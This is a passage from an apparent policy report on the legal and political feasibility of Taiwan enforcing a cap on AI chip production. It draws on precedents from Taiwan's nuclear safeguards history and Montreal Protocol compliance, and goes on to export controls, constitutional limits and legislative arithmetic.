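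If Taiwan broke the agreement, the IAEA's Board of Governors, a group of member governments, would first tell it to fix the breach immediately. If Taiwan failed to do so within a reasonable time, the Board could use the sanctions in the agency's statute, which include demanding the return of nuclear supplies and reporting the case to the UN Security Council. If the IAEA could no longer inspect an item properly, the item would come off the inventory and the United States would regain its right to inspect it, so Taiwan could not escape inspection just by obstructing the IAEA.

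### How inspections survived the loss of the UN seat

The Board approved the 1971 agreement in February of that year, when the ROC still represented China in the IAEA. The IAEA's director general, Sigvard Eklund, signed it in Vienna on 6 December with representatives of the ROC and the United States, although the UN General Assembly had by then given China's seat to Beijing. Three days later the Board decided that only the PRC's government could represent China in the agency.

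Eklund would probably have found it much harder to sign a week later, because the text names "the Government of the Republic of China" on almost every page. But the 1964 agreement would still have existed, so the inspections did not depend entirely on good timing.

The IAEA kept inspecting Taiwan's reactors after it stopped recognising Taipei. It calls its relations with the authorities in Taiwan non-governmental and applies the safeguards agreements on that basis. Any of the three parties could have ended the 1971 agreement with six months' notice, but none did. Beijing had good reason to tolerate the arrangement, because without it the IAEA would have had no inspectors there.

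The agreement faced a second legal problem in 1979, when the United States switched recognition to Beijing. Congress kept existing agreements with Taiwan in force through the Taiwan Relations Act. Taipei had also ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1970, promising not to acquire nuclear weapons. According to papers the White House sent to Congress in January 2014, Taiwan says it will continue to abide by the NPT, and the United States regards Taiwan as bound by it.

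### The weapons programme

Taiwan's defence ministry proposed acquiring the means to produce plutonium for weapons in 1967. Wu Ta-you, a physicist who advised President Chiang Kai-shek on science, persuaded Chiang to reject the plan, and some in the military later called Wu a traitor, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed*. But the military-controlled Institute of Nuclear Energy Research (INER) still acquired a research reactor and secretly developed a small laboratory for separating plutonium, according to the National Security Archive, an American institute that publishes declassified documents.

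Canada supplied the reactor, which had a thermal capacity of 40 megawatts and began operating in April 1973. A year later, India used plutonium from a reactor of the same model for its first nuclear explosion. INER stood beside the Chungshan Institute, a military laboratory, inside a shared security fence, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A safeguards agreement specific to the reactor, set out in the IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Agreement* (1969), had been in force since October 1969, so inspectors had the right to monitor the reactor from its first day.

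The plutonium a reactor makes is mixed into highly radioactive used fuel and must be chemically separated, a step called reprocessing, before it can be used in a bomb. The United States concentrated on preventing this step. *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) published the American government's cables and intelligence reports from those years. In November 1972 the CIA estimated that the Canadian reactor could make enough plutonium for two weapons a year. The agency thought that Taiwan wanted the ability to build and test a bomb, but doubted that Taiwan would risk doing so.

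American officials confronted Taipei again and again.

| Year | What caused alarm | What Taiwan did or promised |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | Talks with Belgian and French companies about a reprocessing plant | The foreign minister said Taiwan had "definitely dropped" the idea |
| 1976 | New attempts to buy reprocessing technology, and an IAEA official's findings at INER | Taiwan promised to stop all work related to reprocessing |
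| 1977 | Contact with a Dutch reprocessing firm, and an unmonitored exit at the reactor | Taiwan closed the plutonium laboratory and suspended the reactor |
| 1978 | Signs of secret uranium enrichment at the Chungshan Institute | President Chiang Ching-kuo denied any sensitive work and any intention to build a weapon |
| 1988 | An informant's evidence, and new plutonium facilities | Taiwan shut the reactor permanently and dismantled the programme |

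The American demands of March 1977 went far beyond Taiwan's agreement with the IAEA. Taiwan would have to put all its present and future nuclear facilities under the safeguards in its agreement with Washington. It would also have to hand over its plutonium, end any work that led to weapons-usable material, and avoid any activity the United States judged useful for a bomb. Taiwan accepted in April. It told most of INER's staff that its reactor had stopped for routine maintenance, and restarted it in 1978 on American conditions.

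Chiang Ching-kuo resented this treatment. When the American ambassador brought another complaint in September 1978, Chiang said Washington was dealing with Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate". He had nevertheless offered to let American scientists live in Taiwan at Taiwan's expense and work anywhere in its nuclear programme.

Taiwan returned to weapons work in the 1980s. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan’s Former Nuclear Weapons Program* summarises David Albright and Andrea Stricker's book on that work. In 1985 General Hau Pei-tsun, the military chief, ordered INER to develop the ability to produce nuclear weapons within three to six months of a decision to do so. The military did not think Taiwan could hold out longer than that against a Chinese attack. INER was also building a fairly large, secret plant to separate plutonium. Scientists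 relied on computer simulations and experiments with conventional explosives because the island was too small for a test explosion.

Chang Hsien-yi, INER's deputy director, was passing information to the United States. In January 1988 the CIA took him out of the country, and the National Security Archive credits this operation with forcing Taiwan to move its research away from weapons. American officials then demanded that Taiwan close the reactor and had President Lee Teng-hui, who had just taken office, sign a new promise. Fifty lorries delivered concrete to fill the secret plant, using most of the concrete the island produced that day.

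The timing had much to do with Taiwanese politics. According to Albright and Stricker, the Reagan administration feared that Hau might seize power when the ailing Chiang Ching-kuo died, and then order weapons to be built. The United States handled the matter privately rather than in multilateral forums, according to The Diplomat's *Taiwan's 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability* (2019). Washington did share some information with Beijing, at meetings code-named "Opera Organizations".

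Accounts differ on how close Taiwan came to building a nuclear weapon. Hau said in 2000 that Taiwan had long ago acquired the ability to produce nuclear weapons but had never tested one, according to the Taipei Times. Burr writes that Taiwan had not separated any plutonium when the Americans arrived in 1988. Both could be true if Hau meant that Taiwan had the knowledge and designs, but a country without separated plutonium could not have built a bomb within days. Hau also had an obvious interest in presenting his programme as a success.

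### What inspectors caught and missed

The IAEA made some of the discoveries of the 1970s. In 1976 the head of its safeguards division, Rudolf Rometsch, inspected the Canadian-supplied reactor and related facilities and found reasons to suspect secret reprocessing work. In early 1977 someone, probably an IAEA inspector, told an American official about an exit port in the pond that held the reactor's used fuel. The IAEA had not been monitoring this port, so workers could have removed fuel rods unseen. Inspectors found no proof that any were missing, but the discovery helped persuade Washington to demand that Taiwan stop the reactor.

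Safeguards under INFCIRC/158 apply to what is on the inventory, and Taiwan was not going to list its secret plant of the 1980s. Inspectors could count the fuel rods in the reactor correctly and still learn nothing about the plant intended to reprocess them later. Albright and Stricker call the agreement weak and suggest that Taiwan's unusual status made the IAEA's job harder.

American teams had wider access than the IAEA but also struggled to establish what INER was doing. An intelligence briefing from about September 1978 reported no evidence of a weapons development programme, although it recommended close scrutiny of some research. The team that visited in May 1979 reported cooperative staff and no suspicious work. These findings may have been correct, since the 1977 agreement had forced Taiwan to halt temporarily. But the agreement was ambiguous enough for Taiwan to resume the work later,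 and the United States got a clear picture of it only from a senior insider.

The IAEA gained broader powers in 1998, when it exchanged letters with Taiwan's nuclear regulator and Taiwan accepted the measures in the Additional Protocol. The protocol requires governments to provide more information and lets inspectors visit places beyond the listed facilities. The exchange of letters suited Taiwan's status because it let the two sides widen the inspections without drafting a new treaty for a government the IAEA no longer recognised. *IAEA*, a page by the present regulator, the Nuclear Safety Commission, notes that Taiwan accepted the measures earlier than most IAEA members. Taiwan has also kept a nuclear expert at its office in Vienna since 1995 to work with the agency, including on unannounced inspections.

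The White House told Congress in 2014 that the IAEA had repeatedly found no diversion of nuclear material in Taiwan and no sign of undeclared activities. Taiwan's place in the agency's documents is still marginal. In a 2025 report on safeguards, the IAEA writes about "States" and adds "And Taiwan, China" in a footnote. In another footnote, it explains that the names it uses do not imply any opinion about a territory's legal status. The IAEA can therefore report on Taiwan alongside states without calling it one, although Taipei dislikes the name "Taiwan, China".

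### American supply conditions

The IAEA checks Taiwan's nuclear activities, but the United States has had the most influence over what Taiwan may do. In 1988 Taiwan depended on the United States for enriched fuel for its power reactors, other important imports and its defence. Albright and Stricker argue that Taiwan gave up its nuclear weapons programme because it could not resist American pressure, although it still felt threatened by China and did not fully trust Washington to protect it.

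Buying from other countries did not free Taiwan from American conditions. In 1980 West German companies wanted to help build Taiwanese reactors, and the IAEA told their government that it could place the exports on the three-way inventory. American officials replied that both Washington and Taipei would have to approve any additions, and that Taiwan's promises to the United States would also apply to the German equipment.

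AIT and TECRO set the current conditions in an agreement they signed on 20 December 2013. It requires IAEA safeguards on all nuclear activities under Taiwan's authority, wherever the material came from. Taiwan may not enrich uranium or reprocess fuel, and no nuclear material or equipment may enter Taiwan or be made there without both offices' written consent. In return, the American side promises to try to secure a reliable supply of fuel.

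The agreement also requires AIT and TECRO to set up an equivalent system immediately if the IAEA stops inspecting for any reason. Until that system is working, the Americans can examine facility designs, demand records and send their own inspectors. TECRO can send staff to accompany the inspectors but cannot unreasonably reject them. Beijing therefore could not end all inspections by persuading the IAEA to leave over Taiwan's status.

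If Taiwan seriously broke the agreement, the United States could stop cooperating and take back what it had supplied, paying the fair market price. It would normally have to give Taiwan time to correct an accidental breach. The threat of losing supplies was considerable when the agreement was signed. Taiwan imported 99.4 percent of its energy in 2011, and its six reactors generated 42 terawatt-hours of electricity that year. The threat matters less now because Taiwan shut its last working power reactor in May 2025. Taiwan's dependence on American weapons and political support has not fallen in the same way.

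### The ozone treaty's limits and its trade rules

The Montreal Protocol is closer to a chip cap than the nuclear agreement is, because it limits what factories make. It caps each country's production and consumption, and defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. It weights each chemical by the damage a tonne does to the ozone layer, so a tonne of CFC-12, once a common refrigerant, counts as 1 tonne, while a tonne of HCFC-22, a milder substitute, counts as 0.055.

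For example, a country that makes 1,000 tonnes of HCFC-22, imports 200 and exports 700 has consumed 500 tonnes. Multiplied by the chemical's weighting of 0.055, that counts as 27.5 tonnes towards the country's consumption limit. The weighting allows one limit to cover many chemicals and gives companies a reason to switch to less harmful ones.

The first version of the treaty would have halved production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the century. Its parties then tightened the rules several times. For industrialised countries, the main dates became:

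| Chemicals | Required reduction in consumption |
|---|---|
| Halons, used in fire extinguishers | 100 percent by 1994 |
| CFCs, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform | 100 percent by 1996 |
| Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) | 35 percent by 2004, 75 percent by 2010, 90 percent by 2015, 99.5 percent by 2020, 100 percent by 2030 |

The treaty allows small exemptions for essential uses, and developing countries have later deadlines.

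Article 4 of the Protocol was meant to prevent a country from profiting by staying out and selling CFCs to everyone else. From January 1990 the parties had to ban imports of CFCs and halons from any state outside the treaty, and from January 1993 they could no longer export them to such a state. Bans on products containing them, such as refrigerators and air conditioners, followed. The text is in the UN Environment Programme's *Handbook for the International Treaties for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*.

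The parties also considered banning goods made with these chemicals, even if none remained in the finished product. The ban would have seriously threatened Taiwan, because electronics factories used CFC-113 to clean circuit boards. The parties decided in 1993 that it was impractical, partly because a customs officer cannot tell how a factory cleaned a circuit board.

An exception in Article 4 lets a state keep trading with the parties without joining the treaty. A meeting of the parties must determine that the state fully complies with the limits and the trade rules, and the state must have submitted data to prove this.

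This exception fits Taiwan's situation well in substance but badly in procedure. Taiwan cannot join the Protocol, which is open only to states and regional economic organisations and has the UN Secretary-General as its depositary. The exception also refers to a "State", and the meeting that decides on it includes China, which joined in 1991. A formal decision in Taiwan's favour would have forced the parties to discuss Taiwan's status. In Beijing's view, no decision was needed because Taiwan was part of China, which was already a party. Governments that wanted to keep trading with Taiwan could therefore find an argument for doing so, but Taiwan had no guarantee that they would.

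### How Taiwan cut its use of the chemicals

Taiwan put the Protocol's limits into its own law. It could not sign the Protocol because of "political considerations" but had followed its rules since 1989, according to a statement the Taipei Times reported in 2009. Tsai's *Environmental Policies and Countermeasures for Phase-Out of Ozone-Depleting Substances (ODS)* (2024) dates the government's regulatory action to 1993, when the Industrial Development Bureau, part of the economic affairs ministry, issued a regulation on the chemicals the Protocol controls. Import controls followed in 1994. Taiwan adopted the timetable for industrialised countries, which gave it less time than developing countries had.

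The environment agency later took on a larger role, issuing rules for controlled chemicals on 4 May 2007 and revising its separate rules for HCFCs in 2009, 2014 and 2016. The Environmental Protection Administration's *HCFCs Consumption Management Regulations* (2016) take their authority from Taiwan's Air Pollution Control Act but define HCFCs by reference to the Protocol's own list. An importer who breaks these rules breaks Taiwanese law, so Taiwan's courts and officials can handle the case without deciding whether the treaty binds them.

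Taiwan also enforces the treaty's trade rules against others. Its importers may buy the controlled chemicals only from countries that have signed the Protocol or from places the environment agency has approved, according to the WTO's *Methyl bromide, HCFCs, halons, carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform, CFCs*, a notice on import licences. Taiwan has not signed the Protocol itself, but the exception in Article 4 requires a non-party to follow the trade rules as well as the production limits. Allowing imports from any country would therefore have weakened Taiwan's own case for the exception.

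In September 2020 Taiwan notified the WTO of an import ban under its 2007 regulation. In the form, published by the WTO as *Chinese Taipei #5967 (v.1)* (2020), Taiwan justifies the ban under a general rule that lets WTO members restrict trade to protect human, animal or plant life or health. Taiwan left blank the space for commitments outside the WTO, where most governments could cite the Montreal Protocol.

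HCFCs are the last large group of ozone-depleting chemicals on the timetable. A country with a baseline of 1,000 weighted tonnes could use 650 from 2004, 250 from 2010, 100 from 2015 and 5 from 2020. In June 2025 Taiwan's environment ministry published draft rules to bring Taiwan's HCFC consumption to zero from 1 January 2026, according to ChemRadar's *Taiwan Revises HCFCs Management Regulations, Aims for Zero Consumption by 2026* (2025). That would be four years before the treaty's deadline, though very little was left to cut by then.

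The ozone treaty has no inspectors like the IAEA's. Its parties report their own figures each year, and other governments can question those figures. Taiwan's ministries licensed the importers and counted the tonnes themselves, so the evidence that Taiwan complied comes mostly from its own data. Foreign governments would probably have noticed large sales of CFCs from Taiwan, but they could easily have missed a modest amount of smuggling or illegal use within Taiwan.

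### Consent or dependence

| | Nuclear weapons | Ozone-depleting chemicals |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the limit | The parties to the NPT, and the United States through its supply agreements | The parties to the Montreal Protocol |
| Who checked | IAEA inspectors, American teams and an informant | Taiwan's own ministries |
| What made Taiwan comply | Dependence on the United States for fuel, trade and defence | The risk of losing trade with many countries, and the availability of substitutes |

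Taiwan formally consented to the nuclear limits several times. It signed the 1971 agreement, ratified the NPT and gave written promises in 1976, 1977 and 1978. But it kept working towards a weapon, so its signature alone gave little assurance in those years. American pressure was not enough by itself either. The United States had great influence over Taiwan throughout the 1980s but could use it only after learning what INER was building.

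Consent may matter more today than in the 1970s, when Taiwan was a dictatorship under martial law. Burr points out that its leaders could then change nuclear policy without worrying about public opinion. Chiang Ching-kuo could accept secret American demands and then let his generals evade them. Both would be harder for an elected government, because legislators and journalists would ask about a costly promise or a large hidden factory. Taiwan accepted the Additional Protocol in 1998, two years after its first direct presidential election, without any known confrontation like those of 1977 and 1988. But it still depended on the United States, so its good record since then does not prove that it would have behaved the same way otherwise.

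The ozone case is harder to classify. Taiwan says it began following the rules in 1989, a year before the first import bans, but the treaty already provided for those bans. Its first regulation came in 1993, the year the parties had to stop selling CFCs to non-parties. The timing suggests trade mattered a lot. But no trade rule required Taiwan to aim for zero HCFCs four years early, and a thinner ozone layer would harm people in Taiwan as much as anyone else. Industry had also found workable substitutes for most uses by the mid-1990s, which made it fairly cheap to comply.

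The two kinds of dependence carry different risks. One powerful partner can act quickly and in secret, as the United States did in 1988, but the limit lasts only as long as that partner cares about it. If Washington had decided in the 1980s that a Taiwanese bomb would be useful against China, the IAEA could have reported a violation but could hardly have closed INER. Trade restrictions by many countries are slower and harder to agree on, but no single government can cancel them.

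Other countries would have less leverage over Taiwan on a chip cap than they had on nuclear inspections and the ozone treaty. Taiwan needed foreign uranium and foreign buyers for its refrigerators, and other countries could do without selling it the one or buying the other, but they could not easily do without its AI chips.

### Limits without a vote

Taiwan had little say in the rules it followed. It has had no seat on the IAEA's Board since 1971, so other governments, including China's, would judge whether it had broken its safeguards agreement. The parties to the Montreal Protocol turned a 50 percent cut in CFCs into a complete ban without Taiwan's vote. Taiwan's HCFC rules refer to the Protocol's list of chemicals, so foreign governments influence which chemicals Taiwanese officials control.

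The objection is weaker for the nuclear agreement than it first appears, because Taipei is one of three parties to INFCIRC/158 and nobody can amend it without Taipei. Taipei can also take a dispute to arbitration and help choose the arbitrators, whose decisions bind the IAEA and the United States as well. But it cannot influence the general safeguards system that inspectors apply everywhere, and the 2013 agreement bans enrichment and reprocessing for Taiwan but not for the United States.

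Taiwan had no comparable agreement on ozone and no vote on the treaty's limits. On paper it could reject a new limit at any time, but doing so would have put its trade at risk. Even members do not always have a choice, because a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered and bind those who voted against. But a member can argue its case before the vote and ask for a later deadline or an exemption, while Taiwan had to hope that another government with similar industries would do this for it.

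This probably did Taiwan little harm, because dozens of governments with their own chemical and electronics industries were negotiating the same limits for themselves. With a chip cap, no other government would have the same interest as Taiwan in getting the limits right.

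## Whether Taiwanese law could enforce a limit on chip output

If Taiwan's government agreed to a chip cap, it would still have to make TSMC and other private companies obey it. When it accepted tuna quotas, it could enforce them through fishing licences, and it controls ozone-depleting chemicals through its clean-air law. For chips, the government has several legal powers over where they go after they leave the factory, but none that clearly lets an official decide how many a factory may make.

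### From signature to domestic law

The Conclusion of Treaties Act (*條約締結法*) of 2015 sets out how Taiwan takes on international commitments. It covers agreements with foreign governments, international organisations and bodies that foreign governments authorise, so it would apply to a text signed by AIT and TECRO. An agreement counts as a treaty if it meets any one of several tests. A chip cap would meet two of them, because it would affect companies' rights and concern a major economic interest, and it would probably meet a third by requiring a change in domestic law. Officials therefore could not avoid submitting it to the legislature by calling it a memorandum.

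The rule predates the Act and goes back to Taiwan's Constitutional Court's *J.Y. Interpretation No. 329* (1993), which also held that agreements between Taiwan and mainland China are not international agreements in this sense. If Taipei negotiated part of a cap directly with Beijing, that part would need a different and more contentious procedure. In 2014, students occupied the legislature for more than three weeks to stop a trade pact with China.

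Under the Act, the Cabinet normally approves a draft before anyone signs it. The responsible agency must send the text to the Cabinet within 30 days of signature, and the Cabinet forwards it to the legislature. Legislators can meet in secret if national security is involved. They can attach reservations to a multilateral treaty unless its text forbids this, but if they change a bilateral treaty, the negotiators must renegotiate it with the other side.

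The 30-day limit does not guarantee a quick vote. Taiwan and the United States signed an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade in early 2026, but the Cabinet had still not submitted it to the legislature in late November. Vice-Premier Cheng Li-chun said the government would submit it after an American tariff investigation finished, according to Newtalk's *美車何時進口零關稅？* (2026).

After the legislature approves a treaty, the president normally signs an instrument of ratification, which the government deposits abroad. Under Article 11 of the Act, if "special circumstances" make this impossible, the president can promulgate the treaty anyway, and it then has the force of law in Taiwan. A chip cap could therefore take effect there even if the UN Secretary-General refused Taiwan's instrument of ratification. But the other parties might owe Taiwan nothing in return, since they would not necessarily regard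 it as a party.

Taiwan had already improvised this method for human rights treaties. On 31 March 2009 the legislature passed an act that gave the UN's two main human rights covenants binding force in Taiwan, and the government planned to deposit its ratification papers at the UN, the Taipei Times reported. The UN Secretariat refused them that June, but the act took effect in December. Similar acts followed for the conventions on women (2011), children (2014) and people with disabilities (2014), according to a table from the Asia Pacific Forum. Taiwan cannot report to the UN committees that monitor these conventions, so it writes national reports and invites foreign experts to Taipei to examine them.

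This is encouraging for a chip cap, because it shows that Taiwan will bind itself to a treaty it has not been allowed to join. It is less useful as a model for enforcement, because the human rights acts mainly govern how public bodies behave and allow time for adjustment. The act that implements the UN convention against corruption, which the Ministry of Justice administers, gives government bodies three years to correct conflicting rules. If a chip cap allowed the same delay, TSMC could make a great many chips in that time.

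A treaty that required Taiwan to keep within a quota would also leave questions open, such as how much each company may make and what happens to one that makes more. Taiwanese courts cannot punish anyone for an act that was not a crime under the law when it was committed. The trade agreement with Washington has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Newtalk reports Economics Minister Kung Ming-hsin as saying that once the agreement takes effect, legislators must still amend the tariff law before American cars can enter duty-free.

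### Export controls

The Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Foreign Trade Act* (2019) contains most of the government's existing powers over chips. Article 13 bars anyone from exporting "strategic high-tech goods" without permission and requires exporters to declare the buyer and intended use truthfully. The ministry decides which goods and destinations to list, and one permitted reason for listing them is to carry out international agreements.

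Under Taiwan's *Regulations Governing the Export and Import of Strategic High-tech Commodities* (2023), a permit usually lasts six months, though companies with approved internal controls can get one for three years that covers several countries and buyers. Exporters must keep their records for five years and show them to officials on request. These records would help an inspector find out where listed chips had gone, but the regulations do not require a factory to report how many it made.

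In June 2025 the ministry added 601 organisations, including Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, to its list of controlled buyers, according to MLex's *Taiwan includes Huawei, SMIC on strategic high-tech export-control list* (2025). Global Trade Alert's *Chinese Taipei* (2026) reports that it added 145 more on 9 June 2026. Lawyers at Lee and Li write in Law.asia's *A tougher regulatory framework is set to redefine how critical semiconductor technologies* that officials treat any sale to a listed organisation as a potential military risk, whatever the product. The list does not limit chip output, because a company that cannot sell to Huawei can still make the same chip for another buyer.

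Article 27 of the Foreign Trade Act punishes unlicensed export to a "restricted area" with up to five years in prison, a fine of up to NT$3 million, or both, according to the text published by Taiwan's Presidential Office. China counts as a restricted area only for 12 kinds of chipmaking equipment, as Taiwan's Public Television Service reported from a legislative hearing on 2 November 2026. Someone who ships AI chips to China without permission may therefore break American rules without committing this crime in Taiwan.

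The government intends to close the gap. The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China* reported that Kung said on 12 October his ministry would add AI servers and the most advanced chips to the control list, which would make unlicensed shipments to China a crime. UDN's *經部擴大管制晶片輸陸* reported that Taiwan promised in the trade agreement to keep its export rules consistent with American ones and to extend them to intangible technology.

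Legislators from the ruling Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) want to write the controls into the Act itself. Their bill would set penalties of up to ten years in prison and a fine of NT$5 million to NT$10 million, according to UDN's *我擬限制晶片、半導體關鍵材料及零組件出口至中國大陸？*. Lin Ching-fu, a law professor at National Tsing Hua University, told the hearing that the ministry could close most of the gap by lengthening its list under Article 13. He thought fines should depend on the value of the goods, and cited a suspected smuggling case in which the buyer had ordered about US$2.5 billion of servers, according to UDN's *管制晶片走私中國 應增加罰則並管制軟體*. The bill's maximum fine is only about US$300,000, the price of ten accelerators at US$30,000 each.

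TSMC sent three representatives to the hearing, but none spoke. Lawyers there asked for predictable rules, a way to appeal, and different treatment for exporters whose customers had deceived them, according to UDN's *綠委擬限制晶片、半導體材料及零組件出口至陸*. They would probably ask for the same protections under a chip cap, although a chipmaker could count its own output much more easily than it could trace a chip through several resellers.

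### An export quota as a substitute for a cap

Article 16 of the Foreign Trade Act gives the government its closest existing substitute for a chip cap. Under it, the trade authorities may set export quotas to carry out an international agreement. Companies may not forge quota papers, transfer exports illegally or evade inspection. Since Taiwan exports most of the accelerators it makes, an export quota could also limit output.

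Suppose Taiwan makes 1,000 accelerators a month and the government lets companies export 600. TSMC could lawfully make the other 400, but customers would have to store them or use them in Taiwan. Most customers would not pay for chips they could not export, so TSMC would probably make fewer. An AI company could, however, install the 400 in a Taiwanese data centre and train its models on them from abroad. Taiwan's electricity supply would limit this, but the Foreign Trade Act would not clearly prevent it, because the chips would never leave the island.

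An export quota would also raise a problem under WTO law, which binds Taiwan as a member. Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade forbids most export quotas. China lost a case over its rare-earth quotas in 2014, partly because it had not restrained its own industry even-handedly. Taiwan could invoke the national security exception, but a production limit that treated domestic and foreign customers alike would be easier to defend.

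The Foreign Trade Act also allows the ministry to suspend trade with particular countries, including when a treaty or "international cooperation" requires it, but the legislature must ratify the suspension. Taiwan has been willing to use its export powers for diplomatic purposes. In September 2025, after South Africa downgraded Taiwan's representative offices, the ministry announced that companies would need prior approval to ship 47 products there, including chips, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan announces tech export rules over South Africa office dispute* (2025).

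### Factories and technology abroad

Taiwan also controls what its chip companies build in other countries. Under Article 22 of the Statute for Industrial Innovation, which legislators tightened in April 2025, companies need approval for large foreign investments and for certain sensitive ones. Officials can refuse an investment that would harm national security or the economy, or that would breach Taiwan's international obligations. Investments in China go through a separate, stricter review.

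When officials review such investments, they apply a policy they described in late 2025 as "N-2", under which a company's foreign plants should be at least two generations behind its newest process in Taiwan. The policy restricts technology transfer, but it does not limit how many chips a company makes with an older process. It also keeps the most advanced production in Taiwan, which makes Taiwan's participation in a cap more important.

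Investment approval could still help enforce a cap. If TSMC reached its limit in Taiwan and proposed a new plant in a country outside the agreement, the ministry might be able to refuse approval by citing international obligations. It would have much less control over a plant already running.

| Power | Exports | Technology transfer | Production in Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permits for strategic high-tech goods | Yes, once chips are on the list | Partly; software and know-how are poorly covered | No |
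| List of controlled buyers | Yes, to those buyers | Partly | No |
| Export quotas | Yes, by quantity | No | Only indirectly |
| Approval of foreign investment | No | Yes, when it accompanies an investment | No |
| N-2 policy | No | Yes | No |

### Why a production ceiling would need a new statute

The AI Basic Act does not give ministries the power to limit chip output. The duty in Article 16 to restrict harmful uses covers AI applications, not the chips they run on. Article 18's rule for filling legal gaps does not provide the power either, because the Act's principles do not address how many chips a company may make.

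Officials could slow TSMC's growth less directly, since the government has a say in the land, water, electricity and environmental approval that a new plant needs. But under Taiwan's Administrative Procedure Act, officials must use their discretion for the purpose of the law that grants it. If the environment ministry rejected a plant to limit the world's supply of AI accelerators, TSMC would have a good case in court. This method also would not reduce output at existing plants.

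The president could issue an emergency decree to avert an imminent danger, as President Lee Teng-hui did after the earthquake of September 1999. The legislature must confirm such a decree within ten days or it lapses. A decree might briefly stop production after an AI disaster, but it would be a poor basis for a cap meant to last for years and to take effect before any disaster.

A lasting ceiling would therefore almost certainly need a new statute, or a new chapter in an existing one. One precedent is Taiwan's law on toxic chemicals, which lets the environment ministry restrict or ban the manufacture of listed substances as well as their import and use. A chip statute could similarly require a permit to make or package accelerators, and punish companies that exceed their allowance.

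The legislature would also have to decide how much to delegate. Under Article 16 of the Conclusion of Treaties Act, an amendment to a treaty goes through the same procedure as the original, so a cap that changed every year could need an annual vote. Article 8 allows a partial exception. If a statute authorises officials to sign an agreement that has no ratification clause and is not called a treaty, they can report it to the legislature afterwards without waiting for a vote. A chip statute could use this exception for annual adjustments, but legislators might not want to give up control over the size of Taiwan's largest industry.

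### Property, proportionality and compensation

TSMC or one of its customers could then challenge the statute in the Constitutional Court. Article 15 of Taiwan's constitution protects property and the right to work, and the Court has held that this protection covers the freedom to run a business. Under Article 23, the state may restrict these rights only by law, and only as far as necessary to protect other people's freedom, avert an imminent danger, maintain social order or advance public welfare.

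The Court applies the words "by law" strictly. In Interpretation No. 514 (2000), it struck down parts of the education ministry's rules on amusement arcades because no statute had clearly authorised them. By the same reasoning, a ministry could hardly ration accelerators by administrative notice without clear statutory authority.

The word "necessary" requires a proportionality test. The government would have to show that the cap served a legitimate purpose, that it would help achieve that purpose, that no milder measure would work as well, and that the benefit justified the burden. The first of these should be easy to show, since preventing a catastrophe advances public welfare.

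If Taiwan alone limited its chip output, factories elsewhere could eventually make up the difference, and TSMC could argue that the limit reduced its sales without making anyone safer. An agreement among the main producers would answer much of this argument, so the limit would be easier to defend in a Taiwanese court if other governments had joined it first.

The company's lawyers would have a stronger argument that milder measures were available. They could propose licensing large training runs, testing models before release or controlling who may buy accelerators, none of which would cap TSMC's output. The government could reply that chips are easier to count than training runs and that a developer may hide what a model can do. Taiwan's judges usually give legislators more freedom over economic policy than over personal liberty, so a carefully drafted cap would probably survive. A very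 deep cut based on a vague estimate of the danger would be more likely to be struck down.

When a rule makes a business less profitable, the Court decides whether the constitution requires compensation by asking whether the owner has made a "special sacrifice" beyond what owners should ordinarily bear for the public good. In Interpretation No. 813 (2021), it accepted that officials may list a building as historic without its owner's consent, but held that the owner deserves reasonable compensation if the restrictions amount to such a sacrifice.

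TSMC could argue that a cap is a special sacrifice because it would fall mainly on one company. The government could answer that the same rule applies to every producer, and that TSMC could use much of its equipment for other products. The wafer plants could make more phone and computer chips, but the CoWoS packaging lines would be harder to reuse because they handle little besides accelerators.

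TSMC would therefore probably not be entitled to compensation for a limit on future growth, but it might well be for an order to shut working packaging lines. A court would still be more likely to award the value of the equipment than the profits TSMC had hoped to earn. The Court has also held that people who reasonably relied on existing rules deserve protection when the rules change, which would favour a long transition for plants already under construction. Legislators could offer more than the constitution requires, and might have to do so to get TSMC's cooperation.

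A Constitutional Court ruling might be disputed. The opposition rejected two groups of President Lai's nominees to the court, in December 2024 and July 2025, leaving only eight of its 15 seats filled. In December 2025, five of the eight justices struck down a law that required at least ten to hear a case, and the opposition contested their right to do so.

### Votes in the legislature

President Lai's Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) could not pass a chip statute by itself. In January 2024 voters gave the Kuomintang (KMT) 52 of the legislature's 113 seats, the DPP 51 and the Taiwan People's Party (TPP) eight. The other two seats went to independents who usually side with the KMT. Attempts in 2025 to recall 31 KMT legislators all failed. A majority takes 57 votes, so the DPP would need the TPP or at least six other legislators.

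The local elections of 28 November 2026 did not change this. The KMT won 11 of the 22 cities and counties and the DPP ten, according to Wu's *Taiwan's opposition keeps control of Taipei in local elections* (2026). The DPP doubled the number it held, but voters were not choosing a new parliament, as Libnanews' *Taiwan* pointed out. In the legislature, the DPP has eight of the 16 committee co-chairs, the KMT seven and the TPP one, according to Focus Taiwan's *Parties name 16 committee conveners for new Legislative Yuan session* (2026). Co-chairs help decide what a committee discusses, so the DPP can hold a hearing more easily than it can pass a bill.

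Of Taiwan's parties, the DPP most clearly favours tighter export controls, though its leaders have had doubts. In June 2026 leaders in Taipei were uncomfortable about restricting an industry that had given Taiwan the world's fifth-largest stock market, according to The Business Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (2026). The current plans owe more to American pressure than to concern about advanced AI. Washington proposed a 15 percent tariff on Taiwan on 25 November after finding nine unfair practices, most visibly in electronics, semiconductors and telecommunications. It could raise the rate to 25 percent if Taiwan's commitments fall short, according to NOWnews' *台美301稅率將拍板！*.

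Neither opposition party seems to have set out a position on the DPP's chip bill. Before the tariff announcement, both urged the government to respond carefully and prepare countermeasures (應, 2026, *在野籲謹慎應對美301調查報告*). The KMT favours closer ties with China, so it may dislike controls that single China out. A worldwide cap would not single China out, but KMT politicians might still see it as a concession to Washington. Some of them said much the same about TSMC's expansion in Arizona.

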